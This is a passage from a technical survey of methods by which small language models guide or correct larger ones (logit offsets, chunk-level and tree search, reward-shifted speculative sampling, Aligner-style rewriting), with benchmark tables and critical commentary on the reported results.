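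Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of mathematics problems, a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a set of programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts at each problem. The averages in the bottom row are calculated from the other rows.

| Test | Guide alone | Large, unguided | Large, guided | Large, guided after extra training of the guide | Large, directly tuned |
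|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 75.4 |
| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 43.5 | 60.2 |

Guidance raised the large model's average score by 7.5 percentage points, a relative improvement of 21.5%. That is 30% of the gain from tuning the same model directly on 800,000 examples of R1's reasoning, and 45% of the gain from tuning it on 1,000 examples. A team that can afford to tune a 32B model on 1,000 examples would therefore do better to tune it than to use guidance.

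On science and programming, the guide scored well below the large model, but the combination still beat the large model by about five points. On AIME 2025, the guide scored far above the large model, and the combination beat the guide by the equivalent of one answer in 240.

The column on extra training refers to a second version of the method. The ordinary guide learned to reason without reference to the model it would be guiding, so Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train it further on 10,000 pairs of solutions. Each pair contained one solution from each model to a difficult problem from a mathematics training set, one right and the other wrong. In some pairs the guide's long solution was right and the large model's short one was wrong, which taught the guide to fix the large model's mistakes. In the rest the large model was right, which taught the guide not to interfere.

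This raised the relative improvement from 21.5% to 24.2%, or about one percentage point on average. The gains were limited to mathematics and science, and programming scores fell, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to training only on mathematics. The mix of training pairs also mattered. On AMC 2023, a guide trained only on pairs where the large model was right scored 51.9, compared with 57.2 for the large model without guidance. Preference training on the guide's own right and wrong answers gave 58.8, also below the untrained guide's 62.2. In principle, training on the large model's attempts could reduce the mismatch described in the previous section, where the guide rewards methods that suit a small model. The modest gain suggests that the mismatch either matters little here or largely remains.

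Guidance also slightly raised the scores of a large model that already reasoned at length. Zhang and colleagues took the directly tuned 32B model from the table and added the offset between a 1.5B reasoning model's token scores before and after reinforcement learning. The 32B model's score rose from 45.8 to 47.5 on AIME 2024 and from 35.0 to 37.9 on AIME 2025, while the small model scored 30.0 and 23.8. This is a much fairer test of whether a weaker model can improve a stronger one, but the gains are only four and seven extra correct answers out of 240, which could easily be luck.

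A 7B guide worked far better than the 1.5B one, raising the 32B model to 35.8 on AIME 2024. The comparison doesn't include the 7B guide's own score, so it isn't clear how much the large model added.

Some failures look like a model imitating careful reasoning without being able to finish it. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The guided model correctly worked out that a player facing 21 tokens can win, but then listed 21 among the losing positions. This broke the regular pattern it had found, and it went back to checking positions one at a time until it ran out of space. In another case, it rederived the same condition for over 1,000 tokens of text before guessing.

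Guidance slowed the large model from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second because the program ran the three models one after another. Running them in parallel would recover most of the lost speed. Longer answers add more time than the slower generation does, because a model that keeps checking its work writes many more tokens.

### Models with different vocabularies

Zhang and colleagues avoided the need for a shared vocabulary by matching each token in one vocabulary with the most similarly spelled token in the other. With this mapping, their Qwen guide improved large models from three other developers on 500 mathematics problems. The largest gain was 25.9 percentage points, for LG's EXAONE. But the mapping is approximate because some tokens have no close counterpart.

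Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, remove the requirement. Computers store text as bytes, which have only 256 possible values, so models that predict the next byte instead of the next token all share one small vocabulary.

The difficulty is getting byte predictions from a model that works in tokens. If the text so far ends in "hypot", those letters could begin a single longer token, or a short token followed by another one. The program lists the token sequences that cover the text so far and run past its end by at most part of one token. It leaves out sequences the tokenizer would never produce, which keeps the list short. It then groups the sequences by their next byte and adds up the probabilities within each group. This preserves the model's distribution, except for the probability the model assigns to the excluded sequences.

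Hayase and colleagues used this to guide Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a 1B pair from OLMo 2, a family with a different tokenizer.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | OLMo 2 1B, tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On AlpacaEval, the guided model only equalled the 1B guide, so the larger model's extra size did not improve the score. On arithmetic, the guided model beat both the guide and the untuned large model by more than 20 points, although the guide scored slightly lower than the untuned model. The knowledge test uses four-way multiple-choice questions, so the untuned model's 27.8 is barely better than guessing. It very likely had learned many of the answers but did not give them in the required form, which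 the guide supplied.

Generating text byte by byte is slower than generating it token by token. English text averages about 4.5 characters per token with the OLMo 2 tokenizer, so generating bytes takes several times as many steps.

### Turning up the strength

Users can multiply the offset by a coefficient α, which DExperts already included:

P(next token) = softmax(s_L + α(s_S+ − s_S))

With α = 0 the large model is on its own, and α = 1 gives the original formula. In the three-token example, changing α has the following effect:

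| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

As α grows, the token with the largest offset takes nearly all the probability, even if the large model alone gives it a low probability. A larger α also gives more weight to the small pair's errors. Those errors can be large for rare tokens, because dividing by a tiny probability can produce an enormous ratio.

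Mitchell and colleagues tried to limit the damage by leaving unlikely tokens at their ordinary weight. A light version of this filter cut factual errors slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but stricter versions raised them to about 0.35. Unlikely tokens don't seem to have been a serious problem when the difference was added at normal strength.

For chat behaviour, users can adjust α to suit the application. Liu and colleagues varied it from 0.2 to 2.0 on the misleading questions and found that answers became steadily more truthful as α increased. The share of informative answers peaked at 0.4 and then fell, probably because stronger guidance made the model more likely to decline to answer.

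Long reasoning is far more sensitive. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues reported the following scores:

| α | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.2 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 36.6 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 62.2 | 19.2 |
| 1.5 | 41.9 | 13.3 |

Too much guidance hurts, as expected, but on both tests half the normal amount was also worse than none. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because raising α from zero would always raise the average implicit reward if the program could sample from the exact formula for complete answers. Either that reward is a poor measure of correctness here, or normalising at every token makes the answers worse. Perhaps a weak offset is enough to make the large model start checking its work but not enough to make it finish checking and reach an answer. In the newer paper, α = 1 worked across all the benchmarks and models, so users may not need to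 search for the right value.

### Steering only some of the tokens

Changing how often the offset applies is another way to limit its influence. Zhang and colleagues' earlier version left the first 100 tokens unguided, because steering from the start tended to produce repetitive text. Without this warm-up, the AMC 2023 score dropped from 62.2 to 50.9.

In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a general rule about when to intervene. They trained a value model instead of using a tuned and an untuned model. The value model reads a partial answer and predicts how well the finished answer will score. At each step it rates the large model's top few candidates for the next token, and the program raises the probability of those with higher ratings.

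They compared several ways of choosing where to do this: at random, only near the start of the answer, by the large model's attention patterns, and by its uncertainty. Uncertainty worked best. They measured it by entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely. The best threshold was usually around 1.0. The large model's distribution in the three-token example has an entropy of 0.83, so this rule would leave its scores unchanged.

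Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results for nearly all of the models. Steering more brought no further improvement and sometimes made answers worse. When Hu and colleagues steered every token, increasing the strength sharply reduced the quality of Qwen3 models' answers to general instructions. When they steered fewer tokens, they could increase the strength without this harm. They attribute the difference to noise in the value model and to conflict between its ratings and the large model's own token probabilities. If the large model gives one token nearly all the probability, guidance can usually improve little and may break the sentence.

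The reward model that scored the answers belongs to the same Skywork series as the one that supplied the value model's training signal, so the two may well favor the same kinds of answers. Hu and colleagues reduced this concern by repeating some representative comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge, which showed the same relative trends.

In most of these experiments, the value model was as large as the model it steered. Others used a 4B value model to guide 8B and 14B Qwen3 models, and a 3B one to guide an 8B Llama model. Guidance still worked, and often did best when applied to an even smaller share of tokens than before. A natural next step would be to try the same rule with the offset from a small pair. The warm-up result suggests that some tokens are better left unguided there too, but uncertainty may be a less reliable signal for reasoning, where a model can be confidently wrong about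 the step that matters.

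## How can small models choose among the large model's outputs?

Logit addition lets the small pair influence every word the large model writes. Zhou and colleagues' weak-to-strong search uses the pair only to evaluate the large model's text, with an algorithm called chunk-level beam search.

### Chunk-level beam search, step by step

The user sets three numbers. W is how many partial answers the program keeps, K is how many continuations the large model writes for each, and L is the length of each continuation in tokens.

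1. The program starts with W copies of the prompt, each followed by an empty answer.
2. For every partial answer, the large model samples K chunks of L tokens. This gives WK longer partial answers. Answers that have already ended stay as they are.
3. The program converts each partial answer to plain text, and both small models compute its log-probability given the prompt. The difference is the score. It covers the whole answer so far, including the earlier chunks.
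4. The program keeps the W partial answers with the highest scores and discards the others.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until all W answers have ended, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

Discarding unfinished answers makes sense only because the running log-ratio estimates how good the finished answer will be, as explained in the section on the log-ratio.

Here is one round with W = K = 2 and invented scores. A user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and the two partial answers are "Let the wax harden, then" and "Wax stains are common,".

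| Partial answer after the new chunk | log P_S+ | log P_S | Log-ratio | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the wax harden, then scrape it off gently. | −14.2 | −15.6 | +1.4 | Yes |
| Let the wax harden, then buy a new tablecloth. | −19.0 | −18.1 | −0.9 | No |
| Wax stains are common, but a warm iron lifts them. | −21.5 | −22.3 | +0.8 | Yes |
| Wax stains are common, especially in restaurants. | −17.3 | −17.1 | −0.2 | No |

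Ranking by the tuned model's log-probability alone would have kept the remark about restaurants and dropped the text about the warm iron, because the remark is easier to predict, even though tuning made it slightly less likely.

In the next round, the large model writes two continuations for each remaining answer. If both continuations of the first answer outscore both continuations of the second, the search drops the second answer, which mentions the warm iron, and can't return to it.

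### Between best-of-N and beam search over tokens

Particular settings of W, K and L turn the algorithm into two older ones. With W = 1, K = N and no limit on the chunk length L, it becomes best-of-N. With L = 1 and unlimited K, it considers every token in the vocabulary at every step, which is ordinary beam search with the log-ratio as its score.

In the second case the large model no longer has any influence, because every token is a candidate, however low its probability under the large model. The search would then favor rare tokens with extreme log-ratios. To prevent this, the user would have to add a KL penalty to the score, which requires the large model's probabilities. Zhou and colleagues avoid the penalty by keeping K small. The program can only choose from text that the large model has sampled, so the output stays fairly close to what that model would write on its own.

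Selection can move the output only a limited distance from what the large model would write on its own. Best-of-N can return an answer only if it appears among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times the answer's probability under the large model. For chunk-level search with m rounds, the limit is W × K^m times that probability. For example, a 300-token answer with W = K = 2 and chunks of L = 30 tokens takes ten rounds. The search can make a given answer up to 2,048 times more likely, while best-of-4, which samples about as much text, can make it at most four times more likely. Typical changes are much smaller. Logit addition has no such limit, so Liu and colleagues' arithmetic guide could make a large model write four hash signs that it would otherwise almost never produce.

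Because the large model and the small pair exchange only plain text, the method needs neither the large model's logits nor a shared vocabulary.

The main source of extra computation is the large model, which generates about WK times as much text as it would for a single answer. The small models add less because they only process existing text, and a model can process all the tokens in that text at once.

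### Positive reviews and better summaries

Zhou and colleagues first tested the search with a simulated human judge. For film reviews, the judge was a classifier that scored how positive a text sounds. For summaries of Reddit posts, it was a reward model that they trained on human judgements. They used these scores, which they call the gold reward, to label pairs of texts, then tuned the 124M version of GPT-2 on the labels with DPO. The versions before and after DPO then guided GPT-2 models of 774M and 1.5B parameters, and untuned Llama models of 7B and 8B.

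One experiment compared chunk-level search, best-of-N sampling and logit addition, using the same small pair and 1,000 prompts per task. Search used W = K = 4 and L = 5, and best-of-N drew 16 samples to match. Logit addition generated only one answer and could guide only the GPT-2 models, which share the pair's vocabulary, but its reported result is the best of five strengths. It did best on film reviews, while search did best on summaries. Most of the large models already summarised better than the tuned GPT-2, and search still brought them nearly to the level of direct tuning.

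The best settings differed between the tasks. With WK fixed at 16, keeping a single partial answer and sampling 16 continuations of it worked best for reviews. For summaries, keeping eight partial answers and sampling two continuations of each worked better, probably because a summary that starts well can still turn out badly. Short chunks worked best for reviews and intermediate-length chunks for summaries.

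The same classifier labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment measures how well the search passes on the classifier's preference more than it measures the quality of the text. In one sample, the guided 774M model praised a show for "its own unique style and style of storytelling that works". The sentence is clumsy, but the classifier measures only how positive the tone is, and it scored this continuation at 5.19, against 1.96 for the unguided one.

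### Guides that are weaker than the model they guide

The AlpacaEval experiment is more demanding because the large models were already instruction-tuned. Zhou and colleagues used two ready-made 7B pairs, Zephyr and Tulu. The tuned Zephyr had a length-controlled win rate of 13.2% and the tuned Tulu 9.5%. The table shows the large models' win rates with and without guidance. Best-of-N and search sampled the same amount of text in each row.

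| Large model | Samples | Unguided | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 16 | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70B chat | 4 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 16 | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B Instruct | 4 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 4 | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

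Every model improved under search with either guide. This is some of the better evidence that a weak pair can improve a stronger model, although the gains are only about three to five points.

With Zephyr, much of the gain comes from choosing among complete outputs. Averaged over the five models, best-of-N achieved 69% of search's improvement. For GPT-3.5, where the chunks were 100 tokens long, search scored only half a point higher than best-of-4. With Tulu, best-of-N achieved only a third of search's improvement, so pruning during generation mattered more.

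Some of these differences are small enough that they could be noise. If each instruction were scored as a plain win or loss, a win rate of 34% over 805 instructions would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. Comparing methods on the same instructions reduces the noise. Search also beat best-of-N in all ten comparisons, so its advantage is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

Beam search using only the large model's own probabilities changed the win rates by at most one point in either direction, so searching harder is not enough without the small pair. Logit addition also did little. Zhou and colleagues could test it only on the Llama 2 models, which share the guides' vocabulary, and even at the best of four strengths its effect ranged from a loss of 1.0 points to a gain of 0.4. Proxy-tuning had produced large gains from untuned models, but a chat model already has most of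 the behaviour the offset adds.

Two reward models also scored the answers, and both scored search higher than the alternatives in nine of the ten cases. The exception was the 70B Llama 2 model guided by Tulu, where both scored logit addition higher. One of the reward models, UltraRM, comes from the same UltraFeedback project as Zephyr's training labels, so it is not a fully independent check.

### Going back to an abandoned branch

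Beam search never returns to a partial answer it has discarded. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in Go-playing programs. This search keeps every partial answer as a node in a tree and can return to any unfinished one.

Each iteration starts at the prompt and moves down the tree, choosing the branch with the highest value of

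R + c · P · √N_parent / (1 + N) · (1 + w · H)

R is the best log-ratio found so far on that branch. P is the large model's typical probability per token for the chunk, N counts visits to the branch, and N_parent counts visits to the node above it. H is the entropy of the large model's next-token distribution, and c and w are constants. The second part of the formula is a bonus for rarely tried branches. Suppose one branch has R = 1.0, P = 0.5 and eight visits, and another has R = 0.7, P = 0.4 and no visits. With N_parent = 9, c = 1, H = 1 and w = 0.3, the first scores 1.2 and the second 2.3, so the program tries the second.

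At the end of the chosen branch, the large model writes K new chunks, each beginning with a different likely token. The pair of small models scores them, and the program passes the highest score back up the branch. Passing back the average instead cut Llama-3-8B's summary score from 2.18 to 1.46. After the last iteration, the program takes the complete answers from the most promising branches and returns the one with the highest log-ratio.

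The bonus uses the large model's token probabilities, so this method, unlike chunk-level search, doesn't work with models that return only text.

Ding and colleagues repeated the review and summary tests with their own GPT-2 pair. On summaries, the pair scored only −0.25 before tuning and 0.12 after. The large models scored as follows.

| Large model | Unguided | Best-of-16 | Chunk-level beam search | Tree search |
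|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | −0.60 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.20 | 1.86 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 2.14 | 1.81 | 1.33 | 2.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 1.39 | 2.26 | 2.42 | 2.46 |

The headline result for Llama-3-8B, a rise from 1.89 to 2.19, is measured against chunk-level beam search. The gain over the unguided model is twice as large.

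It is hard to tell how much of tree search's advantage over beam search comes from the tree. Beam search ran with one setting, W = K = 4 and chunks of L = 5 tokens, while the tree search scores are the best of several settings. For reviews, tree search used single-token chunks, and Zhou and colleagues had found that shorter chunks help beam search on that task. Ding and colleagues don't compare the two searches at equal compute. Their compute estimate counts one pass through the large model per iteration, although generating a chunk of L tokens takes L passes.

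In the Llama-2-7B chat row, choosing by log-ratio made the model's summaries worse under best-of-16 and worse still under beam search, but tree search, which ranks answers by the same log-ratio, improved them a great deal. If tree search helped only because it was better at maximising a good score, the other two methods should have helped too. Perhaps tree search avoided bad text with high log-ratios because it also uses the large model's own probabilities to choose which continuations to explore.

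On general instructions, with a pair of 1B Llama models as the guide, tree search scored highest in 12 of 16 comparisons (eight models, each scored by two judges). It lost to beam search on Qwen2.5-7B Instruct and Llama-3-8B Instruct with both judges. With a pair of 0.5B Qwen models as the guide, tree search lowered Qwen2.5-7B Instruct's unguided score from 1.45 to 1.14 with one judge and from 1.12 to 1.04 with the other.

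Ding and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to trust the small pair. They assume that each small model's probability for an answer is proportional to some power of the corresponding large model's probability. If so, the small pair ranks answers exactly as a tuned and an untuned large model would. But the assumption also implies that a small model and a large one always agree on which of two answers is more likely, which is hard to believe of a 124M model and an 8B one. They allow for an error term, so the strength of their argument depends on how large that error is.

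### Letting the small model write and the large one decide

Search takes a lot of computation because the large model writes text that the program discards. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a tuned small model drafts the tokens instead, and the large model's probabilities determine which ones to accept.

Their starting point is speculative sampling, which Mitchell and colleagues used to speed up logit addition. In the standard version, the program accepts a drafted token x with probability

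min(1, P_L(x) / P_draft(x))

If speculative decoding rejects a token proposed by the small draft model, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model assigns a higher probability than the draft model does. The output then has exactly the large model's distribution, so tuning the draft model can't improve the answers. It also slows the process, because more of the draft model's tokens are rejected. When Li and colleagues tuned a 125M-parameter draft model for OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, the share of accepted tokens fell from 33% to 8%.

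Their method, reward-shifted speculative sampling, drafts with P_S+ but tests the token against the small model before preference tuning:

min(1, P_L(x) / P_S(x))

The program rejects a token only when the large model assigns it a lower probability than the untuned small model does, so a token isn't more likely to be rejected because tuning raised its probability. The program draws replacements from a distribution proportional to P_S+(x) · (P_L(x)/P_S(x) − 1), with negative values set to zero. It needs the large model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and the models must share that vocabulary.

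Li and colleagues' proof that the output follows the ideal distribution, P_L · P_S+/P_S, assumes that these products add up to 1, which in general they don't. In the three-token example from the previous section, they add up to 1.46. Applying the acceptance rule to this example gives the following probabilities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, unguided | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Reward-shifted speculative sampling | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
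| Logit addition | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

The method moves probability towards B, but not as far as the formula requires. Even an exact version would only reproduce logit addition, which has the problem of normalising at every token.

Li and colleagues tested the method on prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless answers and scored the outputs with a 7B reward model. The best-of-N baseline used a separate reward model about the size of the draft model. It drew ten samples for Llama-3-8B and five for the other models.

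| Large model | Reward, unguided | Reward, standard speculative | Reward, best-of-N | Reward, shifted | Seconds, unguided | Seconds, best-of-N | Seconds, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.63 | 5.74 | 6.37 | 6.14 | 6.5 | 58.0 | 10.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.21 | 2.00 | 3.28 | 3.88 | 5.5 | 22.7 | 7.8 |
| OPT-13B | 3.13 | 3.85 | 3.49 | 4.06 | 9.5 | 69.4 | 13.6 |

The best-of-N baseline used far more compute than the new method, needing 640 to 1,280 passes through the large model per answer versus 86 to 115. The new method still scored higher on both OPT models, though not on Llama-3-8B. It used fewer passes than ordinary sampling but was slower in every case, because drafting also takes time.

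However, the reward figures look unreliable. Standard speculative sampling leaves the large model's distribution unchanged, so it should score the same as the unguided model. It scored 1.21 lower on OPT-6.7B and 0.72 higher on OPT-13B. These gaps are about as large as the gains from the new method (0.67 and 0.93), and all the figures come from a single run. The draft models' implicit rewards were also poor measures of quality. They were higher for the better of two answers 43%, 54% and 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

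Li and colleagues report that guided Llama-3-8B outscored two publicly available versions that other developers had trained on preferences, and they take this as further evidence that the method approaches the ideal distribution. The evidence is weak, because those versions scored 4.85 and 5.62, while the unguided model already scored 5.63. The speed advantage over best-of-N is convincing, but repeated runs are needed to confirm the improvement in quality.

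### Problems with a right answer

Zhou and colleagues didn't test their search on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics and code. They leave open whether the search can do more on those tasks than adapt a model's existing skills to people's preferences. They always used a model with supervised fine-tuning as P_S, and they also ask whether one that has only been pretrained would work.

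The closest test is the mathematics experiment by Yuan and colleagues, described in the section on the log-ratio, in which an 8B guide improved a 70B model's accuracy. That experiment used best-of-N, with no pruning during generation. The guide had also been trained on mathematics solutions, and Yuan and colleagues found that the training problems need to be relevant to the task, so a general chat pair like Zephyr might do much worse.

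The guide took fairly little computation to train. A common alternative is to label every step of a solution by having a model finish the solution several times from that step and checking how often the final answer is right. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting these labels takes 38.8 times as much computation as training a scorer on whole solutions. Their log-ratio guide did better than their own version of this alternative, and adding step labels to its training did not improve it further.

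Other studies prune unfinished solutions using a trained value or reward model instead of a log-ratio. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), a 1.5B value model steers 7B and 14B DeepSeek reasoning models by choosing among blocks of text. The value model was trained only on solutions written by a 1.5B model, so its scores reflect how likely a much weaker solver is to succeed, the mismatch discussed earlier. Accuracy still rose with search computation throughout the range tested, so any harm from the mismatch didn't cancel the benefit of searching.

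*Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) compares 7B and 32B reward models as guides for the same search on two sets of mathematics problems. The search was more accurate with the 32B guide for the same amount of computation. The 7B guide chose steps less precisely but still beat majority voting, which samples many solutions and takes the most common answer without a guide.

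## Can a small model improve a large model's answer by rewriting it?

A small corrector model writes the final answer itself, so it can fix a mistake that appears in all of the large model's samples. Search can't do this because it only returns text that the large model wrote. However, the corrector can also make a correct answer wrong.

The idea predates Ji and colleagues' Aligner, the main example in this section. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes a corrector that Welleck, Lu and colleagues proposed in 2022. They trained it on pairs of answers to the same question, teaching it to turn the lower-scoring answer into the higher-scoring one. It also improved a larger model's answers about as well as a newly trained corrector did.

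In *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) trained a 250M-parameter corrector on reference texts for four tasks. The corrector takes five candidate answers from the large model as input and generates a new one. The large model was Google's 62B PaLM, except in translation, where it was a 2.9B model. The scores below measure agreement with the references. "Best candidate" means the candidate closest to the reference, though a user couldn't identify that candidate in practice.

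| Task | Small model alone | Large model alone | Best candidate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing grammar (F0.5) | 59.4 | 59.9 | 63.9 | 62.5 |
| Describing restaurants (ROUGE-L) | 52.8 | 45.6 | 50.4 | 53.4 |
| Summarising news (ROUGE-L) | 31.4 | 22.4 | – | 30.7 |
| Translating into German (BLEU) | 23.3 | 17.3 | 21.2 | 25.2 |

The corrector beat the best candidate on restaurants and translation, which selecting among the candidates could never do. But the large model sometimes contributed little, as the "small model alone" column shows. A model of the same size as the corrector, trained on the same references without seeing any candidates, did nearly as well on restaurants and slightly better on news. The combination clearly beat both the large model alone and the small model alone only on grammar and translation.

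The corrector also needed about 10,000 grammar examples to match the large model alone, and with only 1,000 it did worse.

### How Aligner learns to correct

Aligner is meant for open-ended questions, which have no single reference answer. Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 questions and had open models with 7B to 33B parameters answer them. GPT-4, human annotators and the 70B Llama 2 chat model then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. This produced about 50,000 triples of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. The Aligner correctors have 2B, 7B and 13B parameters.

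Training minimises

L(φ) = −E[log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x)]

where μ_φ is the corrector, φ its weights, and the average runs over the triples. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a different prompt. Instead of the question alone, the prompt contains the question, the original answer and an instruction to edit the pair.

Ji and colleagues justify this loss with a bound. The large model might write any draft y, and the corrector might turn any of those drafts into y_c. The probability that the two models together produce y_c is therefore a sum over drafts:

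P(y_c | x) = Σ_y μ_φ(y_c | y, x) · P_L(y | x)

A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Keeping only the term for the draft y_o and taking logarithms gives

−log P(y_c | x) ≤ −log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x) − log P_L(y_o | x)

The last term doesn't depend on the corrector's weights, so training the corrector lowers an upper bound on the whole system's loss. This holds for any large model that could have written y_o, and the training doesn't require computing P_L.

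The upper bound is very high, however. If y_o has 100 tokens and the large model gives each of them a probability of 0.5, the last term is about 69. Even if the corrector reproduced y_c with certainty, the bound would then guarantee only that the system's loss is below about 69, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The drafts in the training data also come from other models, so a model such as GPT-4 might give them much lower probabilities. The bound shows that the corrector's loss is reasonable to minimise, but only experiments can show that the corrector improves a particular model.

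Before the main training, Ji and colleagues trained the corrector to copy, using triples in which the "correction" is the original answer. They compared this to residual networks, in which each layer adds a change to its input instead of replacing it. This warm-up improved the final results, although they found it hard to decide how much copying data to use.

The argument that revising is easier than answering rests largely on the corrector's ability to copy from the draft. A small model answering from scratch would need the relevant knowledge, while a corrector can keep the draft's facts and change only what is wrong. Ji and colleagues also found a direction in the corrector's hidden states that controls how much it edits. Adding more of it made the corrector rewrite more heavily, and subtracting it made the corrector copy the draft almost unchanged.

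One example in the Aligner paper shows an edit that needs little knowledge. A parent was angry that their daughter had watched YouTube against the rules, and the 7B model Alpaca advised taking away her tablet. The 7B Aligner's rewrite acknowledged the parent's anger, then suggested talking to the daughter and letting her earn the privilege back.

Revising seems less likely to be easy when the draft contains a mistake in reasoning. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) separated finding an error from fixing it by telling five models whether their answers to four-way multiple-choice questions were right. Compared with unaided reflection, this raised accuracy by 7.4 points for GPT-4o but only 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1. The models differed in how often they could fix an answer they had been told was wrong. A small corrector isn't told whether the draft is right, and it may be unable to solve the problem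 even after finding the error.

### What Aligner improved

Ji and colleagues applied each corrector to 11 large models without retraining the corrector. GPT-4 and human annotators compared the original and corrected answers. The score is the percentage of comparisons the corrected answers won minus the percentage they lost. A score of 17.5% could mean that they won 50%, lost 32.5% and tied the rest. The table gives the 7B Aligner's scores for three of the large models and the average for all 11. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA are sets of questions about harmful subjects, and TruthfulQA is the set of misleading questions from earlier sections.

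| Test | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama-2-70B chat | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 27.7 | 90.4 | 95.0 | 82.5 |
| Reasoning about dialogues | 6.2 | 10.4 | 70.1 | 55.2 |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | 18.6 | 58.4 | 5.2 | 27.6 |
| HarmfulQA, helpfulness | 16.3 | 69.4 | −6.6 | 16.1 |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 25.8 | 30.3 | 2.4 | 21.2 |
| HarmfulQA, harmlessness | 28.0 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 26.4 |
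| TruthfulQA | −1.2 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The headline 68.9% average gain in helpfulness is the mean of the top two rows. On the two sets of harmful questions, helpfulness rose by an average of 21.9%. This figure is more useful to compare with the 23.8% gain in harmlessness because both come from the same questions. Ji and colleagues also describe a training set of 4,300 prompts from the empathy data. If the correctors learned from it, the empathy test prompts would have been unusually similar to their training data.

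An answer can score well on empathy without giving better advice. When a user mentioned building a shelf from odd parts, the 70B Llama model offered to help with any concerns about the shelf's stability. The 13B Aligner kept most of that reply but added that it was sure the shelf would be sturdy, a claim it had no basis for.

None of the correctors improved GPT-4 on misleading questions. Its score changed by −0.5%, −1.2% and −0.2% with the 2B, 7B and 13B Aligners. On a set of 817 questions, these changes amount to ten answers at most, so they look more like no effect than real harm. Weaker models gained more, with Alpaca improving by 11.8% under the 7B Aligner. The contrast was similar in mathematics, where the 7B Aligner improved the 7B Llama 2 chat model by 12.83% and GPT-4 by 0.11%. The correctors seem to have had little factual or mathematical knowledge that GPT-4 lacked.

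Length may explain some of the gains in helpfulness. Correction raised the average length of Claude 2's answers from 26 to 90, and Claude 2 had the largest gains in helpfulness on both sets of harmful questions. GPT-4's answers grew from 80 to 128. The 70B Llama model's answers shrank from 286 to 210, and its helpfulness on HarmfulQA fell. Length can't explain all of the gains, though, because Alpaca's answers stayed the same length and still gained 34.9% and 38.2% in helpfulness.

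The judges preferred the corrected answers partly because their refusals were fuller. GPT-4 often declined harmful requests in a single sentence, and the correctors added an explanation or suggested an alternative. Whether this is more helpful depends on the user. In a separate check of the 2B Aligner, human judges gave scores close to those GPT-4 gave, so the preference isn't limited to one judge model.

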